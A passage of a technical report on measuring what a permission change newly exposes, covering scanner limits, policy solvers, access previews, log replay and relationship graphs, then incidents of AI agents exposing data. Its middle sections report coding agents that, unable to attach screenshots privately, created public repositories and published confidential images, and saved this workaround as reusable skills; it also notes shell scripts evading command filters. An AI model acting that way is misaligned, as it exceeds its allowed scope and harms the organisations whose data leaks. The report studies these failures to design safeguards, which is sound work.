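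The 20 missed letters are the more serious problem. Checking another 300 random files from those the classifier didn't flag would have only about a 14% chance of finding any of them. A better option is to lower the classifier's threshold for flagging files. If that raised recall to 98% and the false positive rate to 5%, the classifier would miss only 4 letters, but a person would have to check 2,186 files, about 36 hours' work. *To Redact, or not to Redact?* argues that recall matters more than precision, because overlooking sensitive information can do much more harm than hiding too much. The same reasoning applies to Homes, where a false alarm takes a minute to check and a missed letter would be open to 120 colleagues.

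The association should check the classifier's recall itself rather than rely on the 90% in a supplier's brochure. It could run the classifier on 100 doctors' letters it already knows about. If the classifier flagged 90 of them, its true recall could still be between about 83% and 94%, so it might miss 11 to 35 of the 200 letters in Homes.

### What scanners cannot read

These figures depend on the scanner being able to read every file, but DLP products have documented limits, and files that exceed them may not trigger an alarm.

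| Material | Example of a limit |
|---|---|
| Pictures | Zoho's file service reads text in JPEG, PNG, TIFF and BMP images, a list that leaves out HEIC, the usual format for iPhone photos |
| Archives | Google scans up to 1,000 files within a zip file |
| Encrypted files | Google doesn't scan the contents of password-protected files |
| Large files | Google extracts text only from files of up to 50 MB, apart from its own formats |
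| Recordings | Google doesn't scan video or audio |
| Comments and old versions | Google doesn't scan comments in documents, and a new rule checks only the latest version of an existing file |

The Zoho entry comes from Zoho's *Data Loss Prevention (DLP) Policy and Classification Labels*. A program may be unable to read a doctor's handwriting or a blurred photograph even when the format is on the list.

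Some large files get a partial check that could be mistaken for a full one. According to Forcepoint's *File Size Limits*, the software checks only the name, size and fingerprint of certain files over 100 MB. It takes the fingerprint from the first and last 5 MB, and this has to match a known file exactly, so it wouldn't identify a new file.

Google's limits also changed during 2026. In March, *Stop data loss with DLP* gave a limit of 1 MB of text per Drive file and warned that DLP ignored anything beyond it. By August, *View DLP content and rule size limits* gave 10 MB. For a long file, a report from early in the year may therefore cover only a tenth of the text that the same scan would cover now.

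The reviewer should record unread files separately from files that a scan has cleared. Homes could contain many unread files, because tenants often photograph letters with their phones. If 150 of the 200 letters were in files that the scanner couldn't read, a classifier with 90% recall would find 45 of the other 50 and miss 155 in total. A person should look at the unread files, or the association could move them out of the folder before making the change.

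### Files that reveal more together

Two files that are harmless separately can be sensitive together. Suppose one file in Homes lists the flats a nurse visits each week, without any names, and another lists the tenant of every flat. Neither contains health information, but anyone who can open both can work out which tenants need a nurse.

A scanner that judges files one at a time will miss this. Google's rules test the content of individual files, and the ratings in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* depend only on the text. Comparing every pair of files isn't practical either, because 40,000 files make about 800 million pairs. The reviewer can instead look for files that connect codes, addresses or staff numbers to names, since these often make the other files revealing. The tenant list might also be in another folder that the repair workers can already open, in which case sharing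 the nurse's list alone would be enough.

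## Computing the difference before the change is applied

Calculating new access means comparing current permissions with ones that don't exist yet. A program can list every item and apply the platform's rules to each one, search for a request the change would newly allow, replay requests from old logs, or follow a graph that connects people to files. These methods test different things, so an empty result may mean that the change opens nothing, or only that the method couldn't have found any new access.

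### Walking the tree

The Drive and SharePoint counts in earlier sections came from walking the tree. A walk also gives the file names, which the reviewer needs in order to check what the files contain.

The result is exact for the items the account can see if the program applies the platform's rules correctly, which is harder than it sounds. In *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025) ran about 1,500 test cases through the software that makes AWS's access decisions, a formal model of it, and a program they had written from AWS's public documentation. The model's results matched the real software's every time, but the program based on the documentation missed two unusual cases, and AWS has since changed the documentation. An outside reviewer usually has only the documentation to work from, so it's worth comparing a few predictions with what happens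 to harmless test items.

Walking the tree takes longer as the tree grows. It can also miss items left off a list without producing an error, as the short lists in Drive showed.

On Google Cloud, Policy Analyzer can help determine what access exists before the change. According to Google Cloud's *Analyze allow policies*, it finds which principals, which can include agents' own identities, have what access to which resources. It reports role grants, so the reviewer still has to combine them with the proposed grant.

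According to Google Cloud, the tool reads only the allow policies attached to a chosen organisation, folder or project and to anything below it. If the hospital's reviewer chose one project in the Research folder, the results would leave out the role that the analysts hold on the folder itself. Choosing the whole organisation avoids this, but an agent may not be able to do so, because the version of the tool described in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* accepts only a project. An agent that used this version to find out who can read a patient's scans could miss all 25 analysts.

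### Asking a solver

A cloud policy can cover more people and addresses than any program could list. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues point out in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that there are 10^12 possible AWS account numbers and 2^128 possible addresses in IPv6, the newer internet address system. A *solver* can analyze a policy without listing them all. It takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. AWS uses an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which can reason about text and numbers as well as true-or-false statements.

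AWS's tool for this is Zelkova. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, illustrate it with two S3 policies for a university course. Under policy X, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read both the exam and the answers. Under policy Y, everyone can read everything in the course's folder, except that students can't read the answers. Suppose X is the old policy and Y is the new one. Both policies concern only reading, so the formulas need just the principal p and the resource r:

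```
X = (p = students and r = cs240/Exam.pdf)
    or (p = tas and (r = cs240/Exam.pdf or r = cs240/Answer.pdf))

Y = (r begins with cs240/)
    and not (p = students and r = cs240/Answer.pdf)
```

The solver looks for a request that makes "Y and not X" true. One example is a student's request for `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`. Y allows it because the name begins with `cs240/` and the file isn't the answers, while X lets students read only the exam. A stranger's request for the answers also satisfies the formula, because "everyone" includes people who haven't signed in. A student could therefore get around the denial by signing out.

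To check whether anyone loses access, the solver looks for a request that makes "X and not Y" true. X allows only three combinations: students and the exam, assistants and the exam, and assistants and the answers. Y allows all three, so no such request exists. The proof covers every possible request, including requests for files that nobody has uploaded yet.

The solver therefore returns either an example or a proof, not a list of the files the new policy would open. If the folder held 60 files, the new policy would open 58 more to each student, 58 more to each assistant and all 60 to every stranger, but the solver can stop as soon as it finds the class roster. To count the files, the reviewer has to apply the policy's pattern to an inventory, as with the museum's bucket. The 2018 version of Zelkova reported only whether one policy was less permissive than the other, more permissive, equivalent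 or incomparable, without showing users an example.

### When solvers fail to answer

Solvers are usually fast. Zelkova answered 99% of a sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. But wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For example, according to Backes and colleagues, two widely used solvers, Z3 and CVC4, both failed to determine whether any text matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No text does, because anything that matches the first pattern starts with "a" and has at least three later b's, with one at the end, which is all the second pattern requires. AWS wrote an extension to Z3 for such cases, and Zelkova runs it alongside Z3 and CVC4 and takes the first answer.

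Zelkova returns "unknown" if none of its solvers finishes in time or if the policy contains something it can't handle. A safeguard should treat "unknown" as a failed check.

Organisations outside AWS can use the same approach with CloudSec, an open-source framework. Stubbs, Padhy and colleagues (*CloudSec*, 2023) applied it to Tapis, a computing platform for researchers, and converted one project's permissions into more than 3,000 policies. They proved that only people with a particular role could read or change files in a protected directory. They needed both Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4, because each failed to find some of the proofs.

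In their tests with artificial policies, Z3 still performed well with 1,000 policies on each side. But it hung when they asked it to prove that the pattern `/sys1*` is no broader than `/*`, while cvc5 completed the proof. On another pair of small policy sets, cvc5 hung and Z3 succeeded. Policy size is therefore a poor guide to how long the check will take, so a program that relies on a solver needs a time limit.

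### Several policies at once

Checking policies separately can miss access that they grant together. In an example from Barnett and colleagues, a role named Ace in AWS account 111 tries to read a bucket in account 222. The bucket's policy admits account 111, and that account's administrator has given Ace permission to read the bucket, so AWS allows the request. But if a program uses Zelkova to check whether the bucket's policy admits Ace, the result is no, because the policy names only the account. A program that required each policy to admit Ace on its own would wrongly report that Ace has no access.

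Barnett and colleagues built a tool that follows this kind of delegation between policies. It answered 99% of a million requests within 349 milliseconds. Amazon uses it to check proposed changes to its own service control policies before applying them, partly to make sure they don't allow access that should never be possible. In 2025, the tool was still internal, and AWS was working on versions for customers.

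### Access previews

AWS customers can use Zelkova's analysis through IAM Access Analyzer. Its *access preview* takes a proposed configuration for a bucket, encryption key, role, message queue or stored secret, and reports who outside the account could use that resource. The preview marks each finding as new, unchanged or changed compared with existing findings, according to AWS's *Previewing access with IAM Access Analyzer APIs*.

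A finding describes a type of request, such as any request from a certain company's network. Backes and colleagues designed the method so that the findings cover every request the policy allows. A finding can also include some requests that the policy refuses, but that is the safer kind of error for a reviewer. A preview would also catch a grant of the museum's whole bucket to a supplier's AWS account, which AWS's test for public policies lets through.

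Previews leave out access by people within the account. They probably also miss public grants on individual S3 objects. AWS names the bucket's policy, access control list, Block Public Access settings and access points as inputs to a preview, but not the access control lists on individual objects. If the museum turned off IgnorePublicAcls, a preview might show no new access even though strangers could read 1,200 objects.

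The preview also has to assume something if the proposed configuration doesn't mention Block Public Access:

| What the preview is for | What it assumes | How this can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An existing bucket | The current settings | It misses the effect of turning them off as part of the same change |
| A new bucket | Off | It can report public access that S3's default for new buckets would block |
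| A new access point | On | It can miss public access if someone creates the access point with the protection off |

AWS's *S3PublicAccessBlockConfiguration* gives the same defaults. A program should always state the settings explicitly.

The "new" and "unchanged" marks may also be out of date. According to AWS's *Reviewing bucket access using IAM Access Analyzer for S3*, findings can take up to 30 minutes to reflect a change to a bucket's policy and up to six hours to reflect a change to the account's Block Public Access settings. If somebody changed those settings an hour ago, the preview may compare the proposal with an older state. The preview also doesn't prevent a change by itself, because people using the S3 console can skip it and save the policy, according to AWS's *Previewing access in Amazon S3 console*.

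### Comparing two policy documents

Access Analyzer can also compare an old policy document with a new one. According to AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess*, PASS means that the new document allows no new access, while FAIL means only that it "might allow new access".

The "old" document can be a *reference policy*, which sets the most access anyone may grant, instead of the current policy. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to run this check automatically whenever a developer proposes a change and post the result as a comment. The museum could write a reference policy that adds public reading of `press/*` to the access it already grants. A proposal with `press*` should then fail, because that pattern also matches the embargoed images. The check would identify the statement at fault but wouldn't report that it covers 4,000 extra objects.

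The check compares only the two documents. If someone removed Block Public Access from a bucket whose policy already had a public rule, the documents would be identical and the result would be PASS, even though the whole bucket might now be public.

### Replaying old requests

According to Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies*, the simulator replays access attempts from the last 90 days of logs under both the current and proposed policies, then reports the differences. In Google's example, an administrator wants to remove a user's role without cutting off access the user needs. The simulator suits this task well because the logs will usually show any access that somebody relies on.

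The simulation is much less useful for finding new access. Nobody could have used that access before the change, so the only possible record of it is a refused attempt. The hospital's grant on the Research folder creates 3,123 new person-bucket pairs. If two analysts had each tried one of those buckets in the past 90 days and been refused, the simulation could reveal at most those 2 pairs and would miss the other 3,121. If nobody had tried any of the buckets, it would report no differences, as it would for a harmless change.

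The two failed attempts would still be worth knowing about, since someone who has already tried to open a bucket is more likely to use the new access. But an empty report is almost no evidence of what the change opens.

The replay may also cover less than 90 days. Google Cloud's *gcloud iam simulator replay-recent-access* command replays only the latest 1,000 log entries from that period, according to its manual. At 50,000 requests a day, those entries would cover less than half an hour. Other companies keep detailed logs for a shorter time. Uber keeps logs of access between its services for 90 days, but logs of access to particular items within them for only 30.

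The simulator for deny policies has the same weakness. Google Cloud presents it as a way to find out whether a change will block access that people are using. If the hospital deleted the deny policy that protects the patient scans, all 25 analysts could read 9 more buckets, but the simulation wouldn't show this unless some of them had already tried to read them.

### Following a relationship graph

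Zanzibar, the Google system that Pang and colleagues described in 2019, stores permissions as short records of relationships. In simplified form, some of the records for Audit might be:

```
Priya        is a member of     Staff
Staff        can view           Audit
Audit        is the parent of   Budget.xlsx
```

Under a separate rule, anyone who can view a folder can view what it contains. To check whether Priya can open the spreadsheet, Zanzibar follows the records from the spreadsheet to the folder, then to the group, then to Priya. Sharing the Audit folder with the Staff group adds only the record linking the two, so a program could add it to a copy of the records and compare the results of access checks before and after.

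Only members of Staff can gain access, and only to Audit and what it contains, so the comparison can be limited to those 460,000 person-file pairs instead of the whole graph. At 1,000 checks a second, this would take almost eight minutes. The shortcut is less reliable if some rules subtract access, for example with a list of blocked people, because deleting a record can then give people access to files.

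Finding everything Priya can reach is much harder. Zanzibar's published interface can check one person's access to one object or list everyone who can reach an object, but it has no request that lists every object a person can reach. A program would have to start from Priya and follow every group she belongs to, every folder those groups can open, and every item inside. For someone in a company-wide group, the list could include millions of files.

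SpiceDB and OpenFGA, two open-source systems based on Zanzibar, do offer such a request. The administrator of an OpenFGA server can limit the number of results and the search time, so a short list may be incomplete.

A graph also contains only the relationships recorded in it. If a company copied its SharePoint permissions into a graph each night, a grant made in the morning would be missing until that night. The token that exposed 38 terabytes of Microsoft's data, which was set to expire in 2051, would never have appeared because Azure kept no record of it.

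### Conditions

Some grants work only at certain times or from certain networks. If a policy lets a contractor read a bucket from July onwards, a program that tests her access in June will find nothing new. A solver that also treats the date and network address as unknowns can find that some request would succeed, but it can't determine how likely anyone is to make that request. The reviewer should list these pairs of user and resource separately, each with its condition.

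A condition in a policy doesn't always restrict access. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues compare two message queue policies that look almost identical. Both let anyone send messages if the request comes from a source named "mytopic". One puts `ForAllValues` before the comparison, which makes the condition true even when the request doesn't name a source, so anyone can send messages to the queue.

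A single range of IP addresses can contain millions of them. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (D'Antoni, 2024) explains that counting each address as a separate trusted party can make a policy look public. Whether a tool labels such a policy "public" therefore depends partly on how the tool defines the term, so a reviewer needs to see the range itself.

### Changes between the check and the application

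Any of these results can be out of date by the time somebody applies the change. Suppose a reviewer finishes the count for Audit at ten o'clock, a colleague moves 200 more files into the folder at five past, and the department head shares it at ten past. The 210 people who gain access can also open the 200 added files, which makes another 42,000 person-file pairs that nobody has reviewed. AWS makes access previews available for about 24 hours, so a program could also retrieve one after the bucket's policy has changed.

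Version tags solve part of the problem. A Google Cloud allow policy includes a tag called `etag`, which changes whenever someone edits the policy. A program reads the policy, computes the difference, and sends the old tag back with the new policy. If somebody else has edited the policy in the meantime, the tags don't match, the request fails, and the program has to start again. Without the tag, the program could overwrite the other person's edit.

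The tag covers only the policy, so it doesn't change when someone adds a file to a bucket, a member to a group or a grant to the parent folder. Zanzibar has a different kind of tag, called a *zookie*, which makes a permission check use records at least as recent as a given moment. This prevents the system from applying an old permission list to new content, but it doesn't stop people from adding files after a review. To catch those additions, the program has to repeat the count just before applying the change and compare it with the count the reviewer approved.

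### What recipients can pass on

People who receive access may be able to give it to others or expand their own. An editor of a Drive folder can often share it, and the hospital's consultant could grant herself a role that opens 126 buckets. No program can always work out everyone who could eventually gain access in these ways.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman, 1976) proved that no method can determine, for every access control system, whether some sequence of commands could put a particular right in a cell that didn't have it before. The paper models access control as a matrix of principals and resources, with a fixed set of commands. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they do, adds or removes rights, or creates or deletes rows and columns. Such a system can imitate any computer program, with the right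 appearing only if the program finishes, and no method can decide for every program whether it will finish.

Despite this result, a program can compute the immediate difference. It applies one known change to one known set of permissions and compares the permissions before and after, which takes a finite number of steps. The difficulty comes from the unlimited number of later commands, especially those that create new principals and resources. Many simpler systems avoid it. For instance, if nobody can create new principals or resources, there are only finitely many possible matrices, and a program can in principle search them all, although this may take far too long.

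A reviewer can still consider what access the new editors could give to others. If the 250 people in Staff receive editing rights on Audit and editors can share its files, the reviewer should record that any of them could share those files with anyone else. Even someone with only read access can copy a file and email it, which no permission system records as a grant.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about agents in *SoK*. They imagine an agent instructed to run a program and take a forbidden action only if the program finishes, and they conclude that no test can decide for every agent whether it will ever break its limits. This is a reason not to rely on predictions of what an agent will do with its access, but a reviewer can still list what the agent would be able to open.

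### Choosing a method

The methods work best together. For the museum, a policy check could first prove that the proposal opens nothing outside `press/*`, and an inventory could then count and list the objects inside it.

| Situation | Method | What it means if the method finds nothing | What the reviewer still has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A folder, site or project that a program can list | Walk the tree | Nobody gains access to any item the account can see | The unlisted remainder, and whether the program applies the platform's rules correctly |
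| A policy with wildcards, or more possible requests than anyone can list | Policy solver | No possible request gains access under the policies compared | Settings outside those policies, and "unknown" results |
| An AWS resource that outsiders might reach | Access preview | No outsider gains access through the settings it covers | Access within the account, public grants on single objects, and the assumed defaults |
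| A change that removes access | Log replay | No replayed attempt would have a different result | Anything that nobody tried during the period |
| A system that already stores permissions as relationships | Relationship graph | No new route leads from a person to an item | Links, tokens and grants missing from the graph, and limits on the length of lists |

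## How agents come to open too much

Most methods for computing new access start from a proposed change to permissions. But in the best-documented case of AI agents exposing company data, the agents put copies of private material in public without changing the permissions on the originals. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published on 29 September 2026, reports more than 13,000 internal images in public GitHub repositories, from developers at over 300 organisations.

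### The screenshots on GitHub

Each case that Glow investigated began with an ordinary request. A developer asked a coding agent to change how some software looked, then show reviewers the result. A person can drag a screenshot into a pull request on GitHub's website, but coding agents usually work through a command-line program called `gh`, which at the time could write only text.

Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that the agents first tried to show reviewers the screenshots through a private repository in the developer's personal account, but either the upload failed or the reviewers couldn't see the images. The agents then created a public repository and put the screenshots there.

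At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to verify a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records, and the screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. At a financial services firm, images showed a withdrawal screen for a named client, and two recordings were walkthroughs of the system staff use to move money.

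A reviewer who compared the private repository's permissions before and after would have found them unchanged. The set difference still shows the change, because nobody could read the new repository before it existed. An agent that publishes two screenshots this way opens only two items, but it opens them to everyone on the internet.

The companies' own security checks missed the images mainly because of where they were stored. In 93% of cases, Glow found images in a repository an employee had created under their own username, outside the company's GitHub organisation. Some images were attached to a *release* (a packaged version of a project), which leaves the repository's file list looking empty. Scanners that search text for passwords would also miss a password in an image.

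### The agent's explanation

Glow reproduced the behaviour in a lab with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Opus 5 model. The task was to change the header colour of a Minesweeper game in a private repository and show the result.

The agent needed reviewers to see images in a pull request, but the repository could contain only `index.html`. It explained that GitHub couldn't display images from a private repository in a pull request because GitHub's "image proxy fetches anonymously". It concluded that it had to host the images elsewhere to meet both requirements, "so I created a new public repo".

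In the Audit example, an agent could share a folder without finding out that it held 1,840 files. Here the agent had the two most important facts, since its explanation describes one repository as private and the other as public. But in the passage that Glow published, the agent treats the private repository as a technical obstacle to displaying an image and doesn't consider whether strangers should see the screenshots.

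Glow calls this reasoning representative of agents at many of the affected organisations, but the published evidence for that is thin. Glow describes one lab task and doesn't report how many times it ran it, so readers can't tell how often the agent would do the same thing. The images also showed a harmless game, and an agent might be more careful with billing records. The passage is in the past tense, so the agent may have written it afterwards as an explanation, which isn't necessarily a full account of how it made the choice.

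### Whether there was a narrower way

The agent was probably wrong that a public repository was the only option. Agendrix's *gh-attach*, an add-on for `gh`, stores images in the private repository under a reference that doesn't appear in the list of branches. According to its documentation, the images display in the pull request only to people who are signed in and can already read the repository. This does add something besides `index.html` to the repository, though not to the code under review.

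Another way to post images was known by August. *How to programmatically upload attachments to GitHub Issues, Pull Requests, and Comments* (Sheldon, 2026) describes an undocumented GitHub address that accepts images from a program, with the same effect as dragging them into the browser. Sheldon learned of it from agent instructions published by the software company Intercom. When he told Claude to use those instructions, it attached a picture to a GitHub issue without creating a public repository. He didn't know how long the address had accepted uploads from programs, so it may not have been available to the agents that began posting screenshots in early July.

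The simplest option, which needed no special tool, was for the agent to save the screenshots on the developer's laptop and ask the developer to drag them into the pull request. That would have taken the developer a minute, but the agent would have had to leave part of its task unfinished.

GitHub added the missing attachment feature to `gh`, its command-line tool, four weeks before Glow published. Version 2.99.0, announced on 1 September, can attach images and videos through a new option, `--attach`, which coding agents can also use (GitHub, 2026). The announcement doesn't mention exposed screenshots. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* still described the feature as missing for private repositories.

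Some agents may still be unable to use the new option. It requires write access to the repository and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, the version that companies run on their own machines. GitHub lists two types of access token that work with the option, but doesn't list *fine-grained tokens*, which can limit a program to chosen repositories. A company that gives its agents fine-grained tokens as a precaution should test whether they work with it. If they don't, the agents could look for another workaround.

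### When a workaround becomes a standing instruction

The largest exposure Glow describes was at a software vendor. Agents working for several of its engineers began publishing screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a *skill*, a file of reusable instructions, and were applying it to every development task. They uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, with written summaries of features weeks or months from release.

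An agent that loads such a skill may never choose between leaving the images out and making them public, because it just follows a step that has worked before. Updating `gh` doesn't delete the skill, so agents could keep publishing screenshots after they no longer need to. A reviewer who finds one exposed image should therefore search the agents' saved instructions for the step that made it public.

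An agent can also open too much by running a ready-made tool. About a third of the affected organisations had developers who used gitshot, a small open-source program that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Heaton (2026) reports in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that gitshot uploads to a public repository by default and that its documentation includes a warning about this. An agent that runs gitshot without reading the documentation may not know that the screenshots will be public.

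The default also makes gitshot harder for a safeguard to catch. A command that creates a public repository directly usually makes this plain:

```
gh repo create pr-assets --public
```

A safeguard can search a command for `--public`, just as it can search a cloud policy for `allAuthenticatedUsers`. But a command that passes a screenshot to gitshot needn't contain `--public`, because gitshot adds that setting itself. To catch such a command, the safeguard would have to account for what gitshot does.

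### How reliable the counts are

Heaton points out that Glow sells software for controlling what AI agents can do, and that it hasn't published how it found or counted the images. He also reports that The Hacker News partly checked Glow's findings. It found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot and confirmed from the program's code that gitshot makes them public by default. This fits Glow's count of over 100 accounts that leaked work through gitshot. But gitshot accounts for only a third of the affected organisations, so the evidence for the other two thirds comes from Glow alone.

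The totals vary slightly. TechRadar's *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* gives 343 organisations, while Glow's text gives more than 900 repositories and the page's summary more than 1,000. These differences matter less than who decided to publish. Glow found that agents had discovered gitshot on their own at "several large organizations". Elsewhere, a developer may have installed it and told the agent to use it, which would make the developer's choice of tool the main cause.

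The counts also can't show how often agents do this, because a search of public repositories misses agents that attached images safely, asked the developer for help or gave up. It may also miss images that were later deleted, and Glow expects that more organisations are affected. Mynavi News adds that Glow hasn't said whether outsiders downloaded any of the images.

### Exposed apps and settings files

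AI tools can also build and publish whole applications for people who don't program. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (May 2026) reported that the security company Red Access had found about 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. One hospital's app held summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and another app exposed conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. The companies were notified, and some of the apps were no longer public when the article appeared.

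The 5,000 make up about 1.3% of the total. The total is a poor measure of mistakes, because many people build a web app so that others can open it. The counts also don't separate apps that an AI tool made public on its own from those whose creators chose to publish them. They are better evidence that these tools make it easy to publish sensitive data than that agents change permissions without being asked.

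A study by the security company Apiiro gives more direct evidence of an agent's involvement, although it concerns files added to repositories, not permission changes. According to Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub*, Claude Code asks before it runs a command, and if the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the exact command, including any password, in a settings file inside the project folder. Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on public GitHub pages, with 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories.

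Claude Code tries to keep the file out of Git by adding it to a list of ignored files on the developer's machine. Git doesn't copy that list with the project, so it has no effect on other computers, and it can't help if someone has already committed the file. In 539 (49%) of the 1,105 repositories with exposed real secrets, the commit that changed the file named Claude as co-author. That credit shows that Claude took part in the commit, but not whether it chose to include the file or the developer asked it to commit everything in the folder. Anthropic said it was looking into how to prevent the problem.

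Publishing a private repository, as the bus company planned to do with timetable, would expose any copy of `.claude/settings.local.json` in its history. Apiiro warns that scanners such as TruffleHog mostly miss the secrets in these files because they look for the formats of known keys, and a database password typed into a command can be an ordinary word. A reviewer should search every commit for the file by name and read any copies.

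### Advice that a person carries out

An agent can contribute to an exposure without changing any permissions itself. In March 2026, a person at Meta acted on an agent's wrong advice and exposed data to unauthorised staff for about two hours.

The person changed the permissions on the agent's advice, so a safeguard that inspected only the agent's tool calls would not have caught the change. The change still needed the same check as any other. Counting the incident as an agent changing permissions would suggest the wrong remedy, because limiting the agent's own permissions wouldn't have prevented the person from following its advice.

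### Sorting the causes

When an agent has opened too much, the reviewer needs to find out what it could have done instead and what information it had. The answers suggest different repairs:

| Cause | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had no narrow way to do the task, or didn't know of one | It created a public repository because `gh` couldn't attach images | Provide a narrow tool and tell the agent about it |
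| The tool hid who or what the change would affect | gitshot made the images public by default | Make the tool state the audience and the number of items before it acts |
| The agent didn't check what it was opening | It committed a settings file without looking for passwords in it | Require a check of the contents first |

An agent can open too much for more than one reason at once. If it shares the Audit folder after seeing only the top level, the tool didn't display the full scope and the agent didn't look further. Even an agent that listed the whole tree first would need some reason to consider 1,840 files too many.

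A more capable agent isn't necessarily safer in the first situation. The agents that published the screenshots could create a repository, upload the files and link to them without help, whereas an agent that gave up when `gh` rejected the image would have left the screenshots private. Better models may also be better at recognising that the images are confidential, but Glow's lab run has no comparison between models that could show which effect is larger.

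Removing the agent's ability to publish would have prevented the exposure, whatever the agent's reasoning. Heaton argues that only a missing permission counts as a control, not an expectation that the agent won't do something. In the screenshot case, the company would have had difficulty removing this ability through its own GitHub settings, because the agents were using developers' personal accounts. It would have had to restrict the agent on the developer's laptop or give it credentials that couldn't create repositories in the personal account.

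### What a test would need to measure

There seems to be no published benchmark that measures what else an agent opens when it is told to share a folder or grant a role. The related ownCloud record in *SAFETY SENTRY* tests whether a safeguard correctly judges a proposed link, not which link or folder an agent would choose to share.

A test of the agent's choice could use a copy of the Audit folder. Suppose the agent has to let three outside auditors, who currently have no access, read one spreadsheet. It could share either the spreadsheet or the whole folder:

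```
share the spreadsheet:   3 × 1     = 3 new person-file pairs
share the folder:        3 × 1,840 = 5,520 new person-file pairs
```

The auditors could read the spreadsheet in both cases, so a test that checked only whether the agent completed its task would pass both answers. However, the second answer opened 5,517 pairs beyond the 3 that the task required. The test platform would have to apply real inheritance rules to measure this, because a simulated tool that only replies "success" has no files to open.

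The same task could help identify the cause. In one version, the tool for sharing single files would fail, and a good agent would stop and ask. In another, the folder tool would report the number of files before sharing them. If agents chose the folder much less often when they saw that number, not having it was probably part of the problem. The test should also include requests that call for the whole folder, because otherwise an agent that never shared folders would get a perfect score.

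## Deciding whether the change may go ahead

Before a safeguard can judge a tool call, it has to recognise that the call changes access at all.

### Recognising a change of access

Calls that add a grant are easy to recognise because they usually contain a recipient and a word such as "share", "role" or "permission". Many other calls change access too:

| What the call does | What the request contains | What the safeguard has to look up |
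|---|---|---|
| Adds a grant or creates a link | A resource and a recipient or audience | The resource's contents, the group's members, and the default audience if that field is missing |
| Moves, copies or uploads an item | The item and its destination | Who can read the destination |
| Restores inheritance | One resource | The grants on everything above it |
| Adds someone to a group | A person and a group | Everything the group can open |
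| Makes a site or repository public | One resource and a setting | Everything that comes with it, including old versions and logs |
| Removes a block or denial | A setting or rule | The suppressed grants behind it |
| Changes a tag or a role's permissions | The tag or role | Rules that depend on the tag, or everyone who holds the role |
| Runs a command or script | Text | What the program does when it runs |

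*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) points out that AWS classifies every action as List, Read, Tagging, Write or Permissions management. A safeguard could check every Permissions management call, but it would miss an agent uploading a confidential file to a public bucket, because that is a Write action.

Commands are the hardest case in the table. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files on people's computers. In 77 of the reports, the restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools didn't apply to commands it ran in the shell. In 52 of the reports, a filter checked the text of a command but missed its effect. For example, a filter that blocks the delete command `rm` doesn't stop a Python script from deleting the same file. Similarly, a filter that looks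 for the word "share" can miss a command that shares a file without using that word.

A hold on a change is more reliable if the agent has a single tool for changing access and none of its other credentials allow it to do so. Otherwise the agent may be able to make the held change with a script. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, where the rejection changes what can happen next.

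### What the safeguard should record

Suppose a water company keeps 2,600 files in a Google Drive folder named Reservoir. A manager tells an agent, "Share the project folder with our contractor." She means one surveyor. The agent searches the company directory, finds a group named Contractors and proposes giving it read access to Reservoir. The group has 34 members, including 3 employees who can already read the folder. The other 31 are from six outside firms and don't have access.

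The safeguard should produce a record like this:

```
proposed change:   Contractors can read Reservoir
recipients:        34 people: 3 insiders, 31 outsiders
who gains access:  31 people, all outsiders
newly open:        2,600 files, or 80,600 person-file pairs
most sensitive:    "Bids compared.xlsx" and 45 other flagged files
not checked:       110 files that the scanner could not read
not listed:        0
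counted:           14:05, from an account that can open every folder
later files:       included
later members:     included; 4 people can add members
withdrawal:        the grant can be removed, downloaded copies cannot
```

The "not listed" field needs to allow "unknown" as well as a number. The record also describes the account used for the count, so a reader can judge whether a zero is reliable.

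The record should name the most sensitive files, because a score doesn't show why a particular recipient shouldn't have them. "Bids compared.xlsx" contains the prices several firms quoted for the next stage of the work, and three of those firms have people in Contractors. Someone who saw only a label such as "Confidential" would not know that the company was about to show its bidders each other's prices.

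### A decision rule

The record can feed a short rule:

```
decide(change):
    r = the record for this change

    if the audience is unbounded and the contents are unknown:
        return REFUSE
    if r shows no new access and the list is complete:
        return ALLOW
    if a narrower grant might do the job and nobody has ruled it out:
        return OFFER the narrower grant
    if any outsider gains access
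       or any newly open item is sensitive
       or the unlisted or unchecked part is large, or its size is unknown
       or the recipients could pass the access on:
        return HOLD for a person
    if the new pairs, plus those from earlier in the task, are within LIMIT:
        return ALLOW
    return HOLD for a person
```

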